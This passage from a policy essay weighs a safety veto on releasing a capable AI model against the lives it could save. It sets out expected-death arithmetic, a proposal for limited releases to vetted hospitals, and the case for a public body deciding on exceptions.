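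A safety criterion still allows some releases. If only vetted hospitals and laboratories had access, the risk might fall by a factor of five, to 0.0024%, and the model might still save 800 lives a month. *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* would make such limited releases a regular first step, modelled on Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos. The criterion would rule out downloadable weights, since they would carry at least as much risk as the API.

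The veto still costs 200 lives a month compared with general access. In return it prevents

$$\frac{(0.00012 - 0.000024) \times 1{,}000{,}000}{12} = 8$$

expected deaths a month. Someone who trusted these figures and cared only about the number of lives would publish the model. The veto comes out ahead only if the catastrophe would kill more than 25 million people, or if the developer has underestimated the risks by a factor of more than 25.

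No test can distinguish a 0.012% risk of catastrophe from 0.01%, so an error that large is quite possible. The estimate of lives saved would probably come from the company that wants to sell the model. These are good reasons not to let a developer set the limit aside whenever it expects large benefits. However, the true risk could be lower than the estimate, and then people would die because a model was withheld under a limit it had in fact met.

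The sensible course here is to open the model to hospitals at once and work on the safeguards, which need to cut the risk of general access by only a sixth. If that work takes a month, the veto will result in about 200 avoidable deaths. If it takes a year, the number rises to 2,400, and an exception becomes hard to argue against. A public body that has seen the evidence should decide whether to grant one and publish its reasons, because the developer would profit from the exception while other people bore the risk.
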